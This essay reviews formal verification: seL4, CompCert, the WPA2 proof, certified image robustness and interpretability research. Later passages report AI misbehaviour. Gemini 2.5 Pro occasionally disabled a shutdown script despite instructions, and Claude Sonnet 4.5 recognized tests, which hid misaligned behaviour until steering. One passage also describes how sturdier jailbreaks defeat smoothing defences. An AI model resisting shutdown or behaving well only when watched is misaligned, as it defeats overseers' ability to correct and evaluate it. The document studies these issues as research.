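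*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C. At the same rate, a system of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. The true figure might be lower, because nearly half of the effort on seL4 went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse, or higher, because the developers had designed seL4 to be easy to verify. Either way, a rule in 2009 requiring such a proof for all software would have stopped nearly all of it.

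### Bugs at the edge of the proof

CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language, and its developers proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of the programs they translate. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011).

Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs and ran each one through several compilers. Each program ended by printing a number computed from its final data. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the others, that compiler probably had a bug. The hard part was generating programs with only one correct result, because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and lets the compiler choose the behaviour in another 52 cases.

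Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently compiled others into code that gave wrong answers. LLVM and GCC, two widely used compilers, accounted for 202 and 79 of the bugs, respectively. GCC's developers classed 25 of theirs as serious enough to block a release.

CompCert had bugs too. Six were in its front end, the stage that reads the program, and nobody had proved that stage correct. One of them could make a compiled program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of a processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The program that processes CompCert's output caught the resulting errors, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

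Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's proved middle stages, however, though every other compiler had them there. By early 2011 they had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and could not make its latest version produce wrong code. Csmith had found such errors in each of the commercial compilers within a few hours.

This comparison somewhat favours CompCert, which attempts fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM and so has fewer places for bugs. Csmith also left out some features of C, such as floating-point numbers and recursion. But the bugs within CompCert are more informative, because the same tests on the same compiler found wrong answers only where the proof didn't reach or the formal description was incomplete. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to some of the code that had failed.

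*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found much the same pattern in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems that researchers had proved correct. A distributed system spreads its work over several computers, which must stay consistent even when some crash or messages go missing.

Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that check the proofs. Bugs in these tools are especially worrying because a faulty tool may report a proof that it never completed. But the researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols, despite looking specifically for them, in more than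 eight months of work.

The proofs had therefore worked as intended, and they also made the remaining bugs easier to find, because a tester who knows what a proof assumes knows where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that focuses on those assumptions, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### A property that the Wi-Fi proof omitted

Testing where a proof's coverage ends may not reveal that its specification lacks an important property. A proof about WPA2, for years the standard way of securing Wi-Fi, had this gap. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it and the router exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, researchers at Stanford University proved that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure who the other is.

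Twelve years later, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within range could still undermine the encryption. The attack contradicted neither of the proved properties, since the key stayed secret and neither side was mistaken about the other.

The problem arose afterwards, when devices installed the key. WPA2 combines the key with a counter, and the encryption is secure only if no counter value is used twice with the same key. Installing a key resets the counter, so a device must install each key only once. The 2005 proof did not model installation. Other cryptographers had shown that the encryption was secure as long as counter values never repeated under the same key. Each half of the system therefore looked secure, but nobody had proved that the handshake prevented such repeats.

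Vanhoef and Piessens discovered this by reading real code. They suggested that formal proofs may even be counterproductive, because people may lose interest in auditing software after seeing a proof that the protocol is secure. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much the proof had discouraged auditing, and serious flaws also survive for years in protocols that have no proofs.

Manufacturers fixed the flaw with software updates. In 2020, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, by Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, modelled key installation and proved that the patched protocol resists the attack. If the Stanford group had modelled installation in 2005, their proof would probably have failed, and they might have found the flaw.

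### Whether anyone would believe the proofs

Long before any of these systems existed, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs about programs would not earn the trust that mathematical proofs do. They argued that valid steps are not enough to make people believe a theorem. Mathematicians read a proof, explain it to colleagues, look for simpler versions and use the result in other work, and they find mistakes along the way.

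They thought nobody would do this for a program, because the proof would be too long and too dull, and would become obsolete whenever somebody changed the program. They added that the specification of a real program would be about as complicated as the program itself, and that no formal method could show that the specification matched what people wanted.

The 1979 paper was wrong that a proof needs readers. Mathematicians did not have to discuss seL4's 200,000 lines of proof, because a computer checked every step. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025) that an invalid proof is very unlikely to get past a proof checker, because the checker is a small amount of code that is itself verified. The results for CompCert are independent evidence that such proofs deserve some trust. Lipton's own blog quoted those results in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019).

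Mathematicians have begun to rely on the same kind of checking. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The company's AI model, Claude, wrote the proof in 11 days. It is 13 million lines long, far more than anyone will read, but the theorem takes one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. People can therefore easily see that the computer checked the right statement. The specification of seL4 is harder to check because it runs to thousands of lines, and judging whether they describe the right kernel takes experience with operating systems.

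The 1979 paper was therefore much closer to the truth about specifications. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people had good reason to trust seL4 and CompCert because other researchers had reviewed the work extensively, built new systems on it, and found bugs. This is very like the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought was missing, except that it examined the specifications and assumptions instead of the steps of the proof.

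### From person-years to weeks

AI has made proofs about software much easier to produce. Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that writing proofs is one of the best uses of a language model, because a mistake does no damage, as the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. AI has also made proofs more necessary. Gavran observes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) that people understand less of a program when an AI agent has written it, so they need some other assurance that it is correct.

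Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project took a few weeks.

Anthropic took 239 existing "fuzz tests", which run a library on random inputs to check for crashes, from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. It turned each test into a theorem that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq verified them. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so random testing could only have tried a tiny fraction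 of them.

Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and patched some of them to make the proofs possible. The theorems are about the compiled programs, not the source code. As Keles points out, nobody therefore has to trust the compiler, so errors like the ones Csmith found would not undermine the result.

The guarantee still depends on a model of the machine. EconoTimes lists the model's main assumptions: a RISC-V chip, a particular account of how Linux behaves, a fixed amount of memory, and a program that does only one thing at a time. The theorems do not cover most computers, which use other kinds of chip.

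The comparison between a few weeks and 20 person-years is also uneven, because not crashing is a much weaker property than the full correctness of seL4. An image library that never crashes could still display the wrong picture. These proofs also cover ordinary code, not neural networks like Claude.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) used AI agents to translate parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into a language for machine-checked proofs. The agents tested each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, and the project covers 16 per cent of CPython. It has also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt its memory.

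Demanding proof is much more reasonable now that proofs take less work. In the made-up example in the opening section, people who rejected a partial measure and waited five years for a proven one gave up 200 units of protection. If the wait is four weeks, they give up about 3. A customer can now ask for proof of a property as exact as "this program never crashes on a file under 64 MB" without delaying the product for years. Easier proofs help much less when nobody knows how to state the property.

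### Who checks the specifications

Rocq can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but people still have to decide whether it is the right theorem. In Anthropic's project the theorems came from existing tests, so Claude did not have to define correct behaviour itself. The models of the chip and Linux still needed checking. Anthropic is publishing parts of the project that readers would otherwise have to take on trust, along with specifications that it could not prove, and has invited outsiders to examine the work.

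There is more room for error when AI writes the specification as well. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which researchers asked an AI system to translate into formal language the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system's translation added the requirement that x be a natural number. No natural number makes 3ˣ equal to 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption. A proof checker would therefore accept the translated statement, even though the original is false.

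Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing how hard specifications are. But the studies they cite support the point. In one, 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics passed the computer's basic checks, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. In another, leading models wrote formal descriptions of real software that scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but about 46 per cent for agreement with the code. When the researchers asked Claude to describe how one program worked, it more or less reproduced the textbook version of the algorithm.

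Having a second AI review the specifications helps only partly. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

The cryptography company Succinct had a better experience when it used Claude to check the mathematics of one of its own papers. The check took only one to two times as long as writing the paper and exposed a real bug. Succinct writes in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that it never caught Claude cheating. When a human mistake had made a theorem too weak, Claude proved the stronger version the paper needed. But the company found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the statements easier for people to review.

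Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how a proof about a model of the company's blockchain software could miss bugs that arose where the real code differed from the model. The company now also proves properties of the code itself, and one such proof exposed a fault that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

### Where the false confidence came from

In nearly all of these failures, the theorem still held. Apart from the two bugs in the checking tools, the problems came from code that hadn't been proved correct, wrong assumptions, or properties the proofs didn't cover. False confidence came mostly from how people read the proofs, especially how they summarized them. For example, they shortened "the key stays secret and each side knows who the other is" to "Wi-Fi is secure".

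The same thing still happens. In October 2025 the makers of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computer ran a program correctly, announced a project to formally verify all of its core components. After a bug was found, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. In April 2026 somebody ran random tests on a formally verified compression library and found real problems. John Regehr, a co-author of the CompCert study, called this very similar to what had happened to him some 15 years earlier (Regehr, 2026).

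Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and always name the property that was proved. Keles estimates that AI may have multiplied the amount of such software a thousandfold, so most of it cannot get the slow scrutiny that seL4 and CompCert received.

Developers who advertise a proof share the blame with readers, because they know most users can't evaluate a list of assumptions about caches and boot code. Whoever demands the proof is also responsible. Suppose a law required proof that a sorting program is correct, without defining "correct". A developer could prove that the program always returns a list in the right order, but a program that threw away the data and returned an empty list would also pass. The customer also needs proof that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. Adding that requirement takes one sentence for a sorting program, but the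 WPA2 proof stood for twelve years before anyone showed what it had left out.

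## Image classifiers with certified robustness

Nobody can write a formal specification for "this picture shows a cat", as they can for a sorting program. Researchers who wanted proofs about image classifiers, the neural networks that label pictures, therefore chose a property they could state exactly: if a picture changes by less than a set amount, its label stays the same. They have worked on this property for about a decade, long enough to ask whether the preference for provable results misdirected the field.

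### Why researchers wanted certificates

Classifiers often lack this property. In 2013 researchers showed that a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture it had got right. An input designed to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example.

Many groups published defences, and other groups kept breaking them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, none of which came with a proof. Seven of them looked strong only because they disrupted the calculation that standard attacks use to search for a harmful change, even though such changes still existed. Better attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's designers had set. Adversarial training,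 which trains the classifier on adversarial examples, was one defence that held up better. It still labelled 47 per cent of pictures correctly under attack.

The broken defences had passed peer review because of their test results, so it was reasonable to demand stronger evidence. A certificate covers every change to an image up to a stated size, not just the attacks somebody tried.

### How randomized smoothing works

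The first certification methods analysed a network's internals and did not scale to large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved a method that works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs.

The method makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to each one. The network labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. A small deliberate change to the picture has little effect because the noise is much larger.

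The guarantee takes the form of a radius. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, that the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the network gives the winning label to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then no change smaller than R can alter the answer, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The size of a change to a picture is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values.

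Changing the picture by an amount d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The proof considers the worst possible network for this move, one whose boundary between the two labels is flat and at right angles to the move. For that network, the winning label's share of the votes falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. With any other network that has the same p, the label keeps at least that share.

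Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. Each certificate is therefore a statistical bound with up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, although the theorem behind it is proven.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The smoothed classifier gave a correct and certified answer for 49 per cent of the pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at a radius of 1, and 12 per cent at a radius of 3. The noise also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. The version that did best at a radius of 1 labelled 57 per cent of them correctly, compared with 78 per cent for an ordinary network that Athalye and colleagues used.

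### What a radius of 1.16 covers

If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, that R is about 297 steps.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, since each pixel has one for red, one for green and one for blue. If an attacker changes every value equally, the certificate covers a change of up to 297 divided by the square root of 150,528, or about three quarters of a step per value. Brightening the whole picture by one step therefore falls outside the certificate. The certificate covers larger changes to fewer values, such as about 9 steps on each of 1,000 values.

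Even small movements of the picture fall far outside the certified radius. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel replaces every value with its neighbour's. If neighbouring values typically differ by 10 steps, the total change is about 3,900 steps, or 13 times the radius. Rotating the picture by one degree moves its corners by almost three pixels. The classifier may well label the shifted or rotated picture correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee that it will.

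Researchers have tried to certify more natural changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that cover regions of other shapes, and results on the method's limits. Others have used different methods to certify a robot's view of a room as its camera moves. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes this task among its benchmarks, with movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of 0.00025 degrees. A working robot's camera would move much further between pictures.

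### Attackers who ignore the rules

Even a perfect defence against tiny changes to an image might not stop a real attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers shared roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly, as measured by a mathematical distance. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, but could not find a convincing one.

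Gilmer and colleagues gave mostly everyday examples of attackers who don't need to be subtle. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the video, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers design their images from scratch. In researchers' favourite example, somebody subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over would be easier. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since some blow down in the wind. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists subtle changes but is worse at recognizing ordinary stop signs.

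This is strong evidence that the field had a narrow view of security, but weaker evidence that the demand for proof caused it. Researchers used the same rules for the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, which had no proofs. They liked the rules because they could easily score and compare defences with them. The demand for proof probably made researchers more attached to the rules, since a certificate needs an exactly defined region, and a maximum distance defines one.

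The narrow problem also has some relevance to security. An attacker who is free to do anything can make tiny changes, so a classifier must withstand tiny changes to be secure, although this is far from sufficient.

### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate shows that a label is stable, but not that it is correct. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this by making changes to pictures that were larger than the certified radius but still looked natural. The changes moved a picture well inside a region where the classifier consistently gave the wrong label, so the classifier certified that label. In one case the altered picture received a radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original.

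The certificates were true, because no small change to the altered picture would have changed its wrong label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the altered pictures had a larger average certified radius than the originals at every noise level tested. On ImageNet, their average radius was about the same as the originals' at the lowest noise level and smaller at the other two. A large radius is therefore poor evidence that nobody has tampered with a picture.

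*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) adds that certificates can help an attacker find smaller harmful changes, and warns that they may give users a false sense of security. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) also worry about what users expect when they hear the word "guaranteed", and complain that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. These arguments about how people might react do not show how often anyone has trusted a certificate too much.

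Some certificates were false. Computers round numbers as they calculate, but many network verifiers did not account for this. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that violated a verifier's guarantees because of rounding errors. This is worse than most of the software failures in the previous section, where the theorem still held.

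Rounding still complicates verification. The 2026 competition tightened its rules so that a tool can no longer overturn another tool's proof with a counterexample that works only if the judges allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in very close cases can still depend on details of how a computer runs the network. The winning tool gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-place tool gave 94. The organizers want every verifier to eventually produce a proof that other software can check, as tools for verifying ordinary software already do.

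### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams submitted tools. Eleven did in 2026. The largest network in the 2026 contest had 138 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, but some of the verification problems for it covered changes to only one pixel. Another benchmark used vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Its proposers had shrunk them to about 70,000 parameters to make them easier to verify.

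The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. This 94 per cent rate partly reflects the choice of problems, which had to be small enough to run within a time limit. The second-place tool was new. A team at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, so AI is making this kind of verification easier too.

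Certified classifiers remain weak. One benchmark uses some of the best available for CIFAR-10. If an attacker may change every value in a picture by up to 2 steps out of 255, the better of two networks gives a correct and certified answer for 66 per cent of the pictures. If the limit is 8 steps, the figure is about 35 per cent, and the network that achieves this labels only 57 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, whereas an ordinary network reached 95 per cent in 2018. True robustness may be slightly higher than certified robustness, because about 5 per cent of all the checks on these and similar networks timed out after 1,000 seconds.

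### Certificates for language models

Language models are harder to certify, partly because text has no obvious equivalent of a slight change in brightness. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains another obstacle. A verifier with access only to a model's answers may have to try every possible input, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. Practical verification therefore needs a set of inputs whose structure the verifier can use.

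The results so far cover small parts of small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of the attention mechanism, which combines information from different words, in the first two layers of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) works on one layer at a time because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. Ladner and Althoff also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases. A better verifier would not help in those cases, because the property it would have to prove is false.

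Researchers have also used smoothing to defend against jailbreaks. A method called SmoothLLM makes several copies of a user's request, changes some characters in each at random, and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes it as providing the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. But the certificate assumes that changing a certain number of characters always makes the attack fail.

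Suppose, for illustration, that the method uses ten copies, and the defence works if at least five of them do not produce a harmful response. If each copy has an 80 per cent chance of being harmless, the defence works more than 99 per cent of the time. If a sturdier attack lowers that chance to 40 per cent, the defence works about 37 per cent of the time. The formula is correct in both cases, but an attacker can choose a sturdier attack, such as an attempt to persuade the model in ordinary language, which might survive a few spelling mistakes.

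*Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces the strict assumption with a probability that researchers estimate from data. This is more realistic, but data about known attacks may not apply to new ones. Other researchers have kept developing the approach. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) hides random parts of the user's request, because the noise that Cohen and colleagues added to pictures makes no sense for words. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theory for defences of this general kind. The words "provable" and "guaranteed" in these titles may encourage the expectations that worry Cullen and colleagues.

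### Whether the effort was wasted

Nicholas Carlini, who helped to break the defences of 2018, thinks the wider field has made little progress since. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, points out that even robustness to small changes in pictures remains largely unsolved after a decade. It argues that research on language models is in a worse state because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Researchers usually use another language model to judge answers, and that model can also be wrong or open to attack. There is also no natural limit on what an attacker may type, and people still find better attacks than automatic searches do.

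Rando and colleagues recommend more work on neat mathematical problems, at least for research that aims at scientific understanding, because researchers who can't solve a small problem with clear rules have little hope of solving a larger one without any. They also set out the opposing view, that the field is finally working on real attacks and should expect the work to be messier. They accept that demonstrating a real danger is valuable even if nobody can measure it exactly, and they ask researchers to make clear in each paper whether they are trying to secure a system or to understand a problem.

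After 2018, researchers also raised standards without relying on proof. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes how the field set up public leaderboards that tested every defence with the same attacks and excluded defences too obscure to test properly. Ghiasi and colleagues noted that many of the leading defences on such leaderboards had no certificates, and that most of these uncertified defences used adversarial training. Adversarial training was only a partial measure, but it did better than provable defences at the narrow task of resisting known attacks on images.

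Leaderboards may work less well for language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* counts more than 50 published defences that later attacks defeated, but predicts that fewer will be exposed this way in future because attacking a large model takes so much time and computing power. If so, weak defences could go unchallenged for longer, and a proof that doesn't rely on many people attacking the defence would become more valuable.

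Certification has also produced tools useful beyond images. The 2026 competition includes 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, so engineers can state requirements for whole ranges of situations instead of tiny neighbourhoods around single examples. When researchers first checked these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. The competition now allows about two minutes per check. Other benchmarks cover drone controllers and software that estimates when an aircraft part will wear out.

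Research on certified robustness for images therefore seems to have been a poor way to secure image classifiers but a fairly good way to develop verification methods. Its main drawback was that it took up the time of researchers who might have studied more realistic attacks, and nobody has measured how much. It probably delayed few protections, because certification was mostly a research goal and not a requirement for using a defence. A rule that accepted only certified defences would have been much more harmful. In 2018 it would have excluded adversarial training, one of the few defences that still worked after Athalye and colleagues attacked it.

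## Interpretability research: complete explanation or useful partial tools

A robustness certificate guarantees that a network's answer will stay the same if its input changes by less than a set amount, but it doesn't explain why the network gives that answer. Interpretability researchers look for the reasons inside the network. Many once hoped to explain networks so completely that the explanation could support a guarantee of safety. Since late 2025, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both announced a shift towards tools that explain only part of what a model does.

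### Reading a network like source code

A neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and transforms the list layer by layer to produce an answer. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number, but the numbers alone don't show what the network is calculating.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong contributor testingthewaters (2026) quotes a 2021 paper in which Elhage and colleagues compared interpretability research to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this would explain known safety problems, expose new ones, and perhaps even predict problems in models not yet built.

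The idea of completely explaining a model attracted safety researchers because a model that pursues its developers' intended aims could pass the same tests as one that behaves well only while people are watching. Any difference between the two must lie in their calculations, so a complete explanation would reveal it. The explanation would also apply to inputs that nobody had tried.

### Proofs built from explanations

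In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether an explanation of a network can support a guarantee about its performance. They trained 151 very small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92 per cent of inputs.

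A computer can prove the exact accuracy of a network with only about 16.8 million possible inputs by trying them all. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of how the network works. The same approach would be hopeless for a language model, which has vastly more possible inputs.

Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks did the task. A network gives each of the four numbers a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. It then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

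They used this knowledge to write shorter proofs. One kind relies mainly on the fact that, in a network this simple, mixed inputs are no harder than repetitive ones. To show that the network handles 12, 50, 7, 30, they only need to check inputs that combine 50 and 30 with at most one of the other two numbers. This cuts the work to about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer, and the proof still guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. Of the proofs that were shorter still, the best used the whole explanation and needed only about 2 million operations, but the accuracy it guaranteed was only 70.2 per cent.

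The networks were equally accurate in all three cases. The shorter proofs guaranteed less because a proof must cover the worst possible combination of whatever it leaves unexplained. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each adding or subtracting 1. If the signs are random, the errors will mostly cancel and the total will typically be about 10, but a proof that doesn't establish the signs must allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified three parts of a network separately, their limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude above the real error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

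They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, the difficulty would grow with every layer, and a large model might be quite safe even if no one could write a manageable proof that it is. The networks they studied had a single layer and lacked components that language models have. The networks' task also had an exact definition of success, which most of a chatbot's tasks lack.

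More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so a proof can be used to test how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this more modest use.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, thinks proof is too strict a standard for neural networks. It wants a method that turns an explanation into a good estimate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from mathematicians' common informal practice of treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

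Suppose a model does something dangerous only when two internal switches are on together. One is on for 1 per cent of inputs and the other for 2 per cent. From these facts alone, we can prove only that the model is dangerous on between 0 and 1 per cent of inputs. The presumption of independence gives an estimate of 0.02 per cent, or one input in 5,000. If somebody notices that both switches respond to the same word, the estimate has to rise, possibly to 1 per cent. A valid proof never needs this kind of revision, but the range it gives here is much less precise than the estimate.

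Mathematicians have used such reasoning on serious problems. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions a heuristic argument from 1971 for Fermat's last theorem. In a rough version for fifth powers, there are about a million ways to choose a and b from the numbers up to 1,000. The sum a⁵ + b⁵ is around 10¹⁵, and only about one number in a trillion of that size is a fifth power. The expected number of solutions is therefore about one in a million, and it gets smaller as the numbers get larger.

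For cubes, however, the same argument implies that there are infinitely many solutions, when there are none, because cubes have a hidden structure that the presumption does not account for. Christiano and colleagues leave as their main open problem whether any general method can accept the good arguments of this kind without also accepting bad ones. This matters for safety because a model that hides something has the kind of structure that a careless estimate would miss.

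Estimates based on a network's structure could be most valuable for very rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses the example of a combination lock. If only one of a million combinations opens the lock, somebody who tries a thousand at random has a 99.9 per cent chance of failing, and would then have learned almost nothing about whether the lock can open. Somebody who examines the mechanism could work out that one combination opens it. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton discusses a more general conjecture that people should be able to estimate anything from a network's structure at least as well as they can by random sampling.

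In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. They summarize the activations in each layer by their averages, how they vary together and, for greater accuracy, how far they depart from a bell curve. They calculate each layer's summary from the previous layer's summary.

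Wu and colleagues prove that when the required accuracy is high enough, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers, each 256 neurons wide, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Its advantage was greater for rarer events.

But these were random, untrained networks. The method also works poorly on deep networks. If the researchers' conjecture about its errors is right, making a network 16 times as deep could make the squared error about 4,000 times as large for a version that tracks three levels of summary. ARC has yet to show comparable results for trained networks, which are the ones that could have hidden aims.

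The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had described the basic algorithm in 2022, but its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits the new results to a decision to concentrate on beating random sampling. In *ARC progress update*, an ARC researcher reports that 2025 brought the fastest progress since at least 2022. Beating sampling was an intermediate goal, and it helped because researchers could tell whether they had reached it. ARC hasn't lowered its final aim, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* still describes as "full, algorithmic understanding", in contrast to the partial, human understanding that most of the field seeks.

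### The turn to partial tools

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also wanted goals it could check, but went further by dropping complete explanation as its main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels "far out of reach". They think a network has some clear structure that drives most of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure but little on the rest.

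Their disappointment with sparse autoencoders was an important part of this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to split a model's activations into features that people can interpret. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately the features could reproduce the original activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error needed to be or how much reducing it helped.

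The team learned more when it tried the features on practical tasks. It had predicted, for example, that classifiers built from them would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features were still good at revealing things nobody had been looking for, such as a model's hidden goal.

This is fairly good evidence that the search for complete explanations misdirected some research. But much of the problem was how progress was measured, since ARC kept an equally ambitious aim and did better once it had a more meaningful test.

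Nanda and colleagues' best example of a partial tool comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with that recognition and subtracted it, a technique called steering. The rate rose to about 8 per cent. Steering corrected a dangerously reassuring result even though the researchers hadn't explained how the model worked.

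The correction is uncertain too. Nanda and colleagues point out that such a pattern might also contain ideas related to bad behaviour, so subtracting it could have caused the misconduct rather than uncovered it. They doubt that this happened here.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without special tools. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after researchers told it to allow the shutdown. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied.

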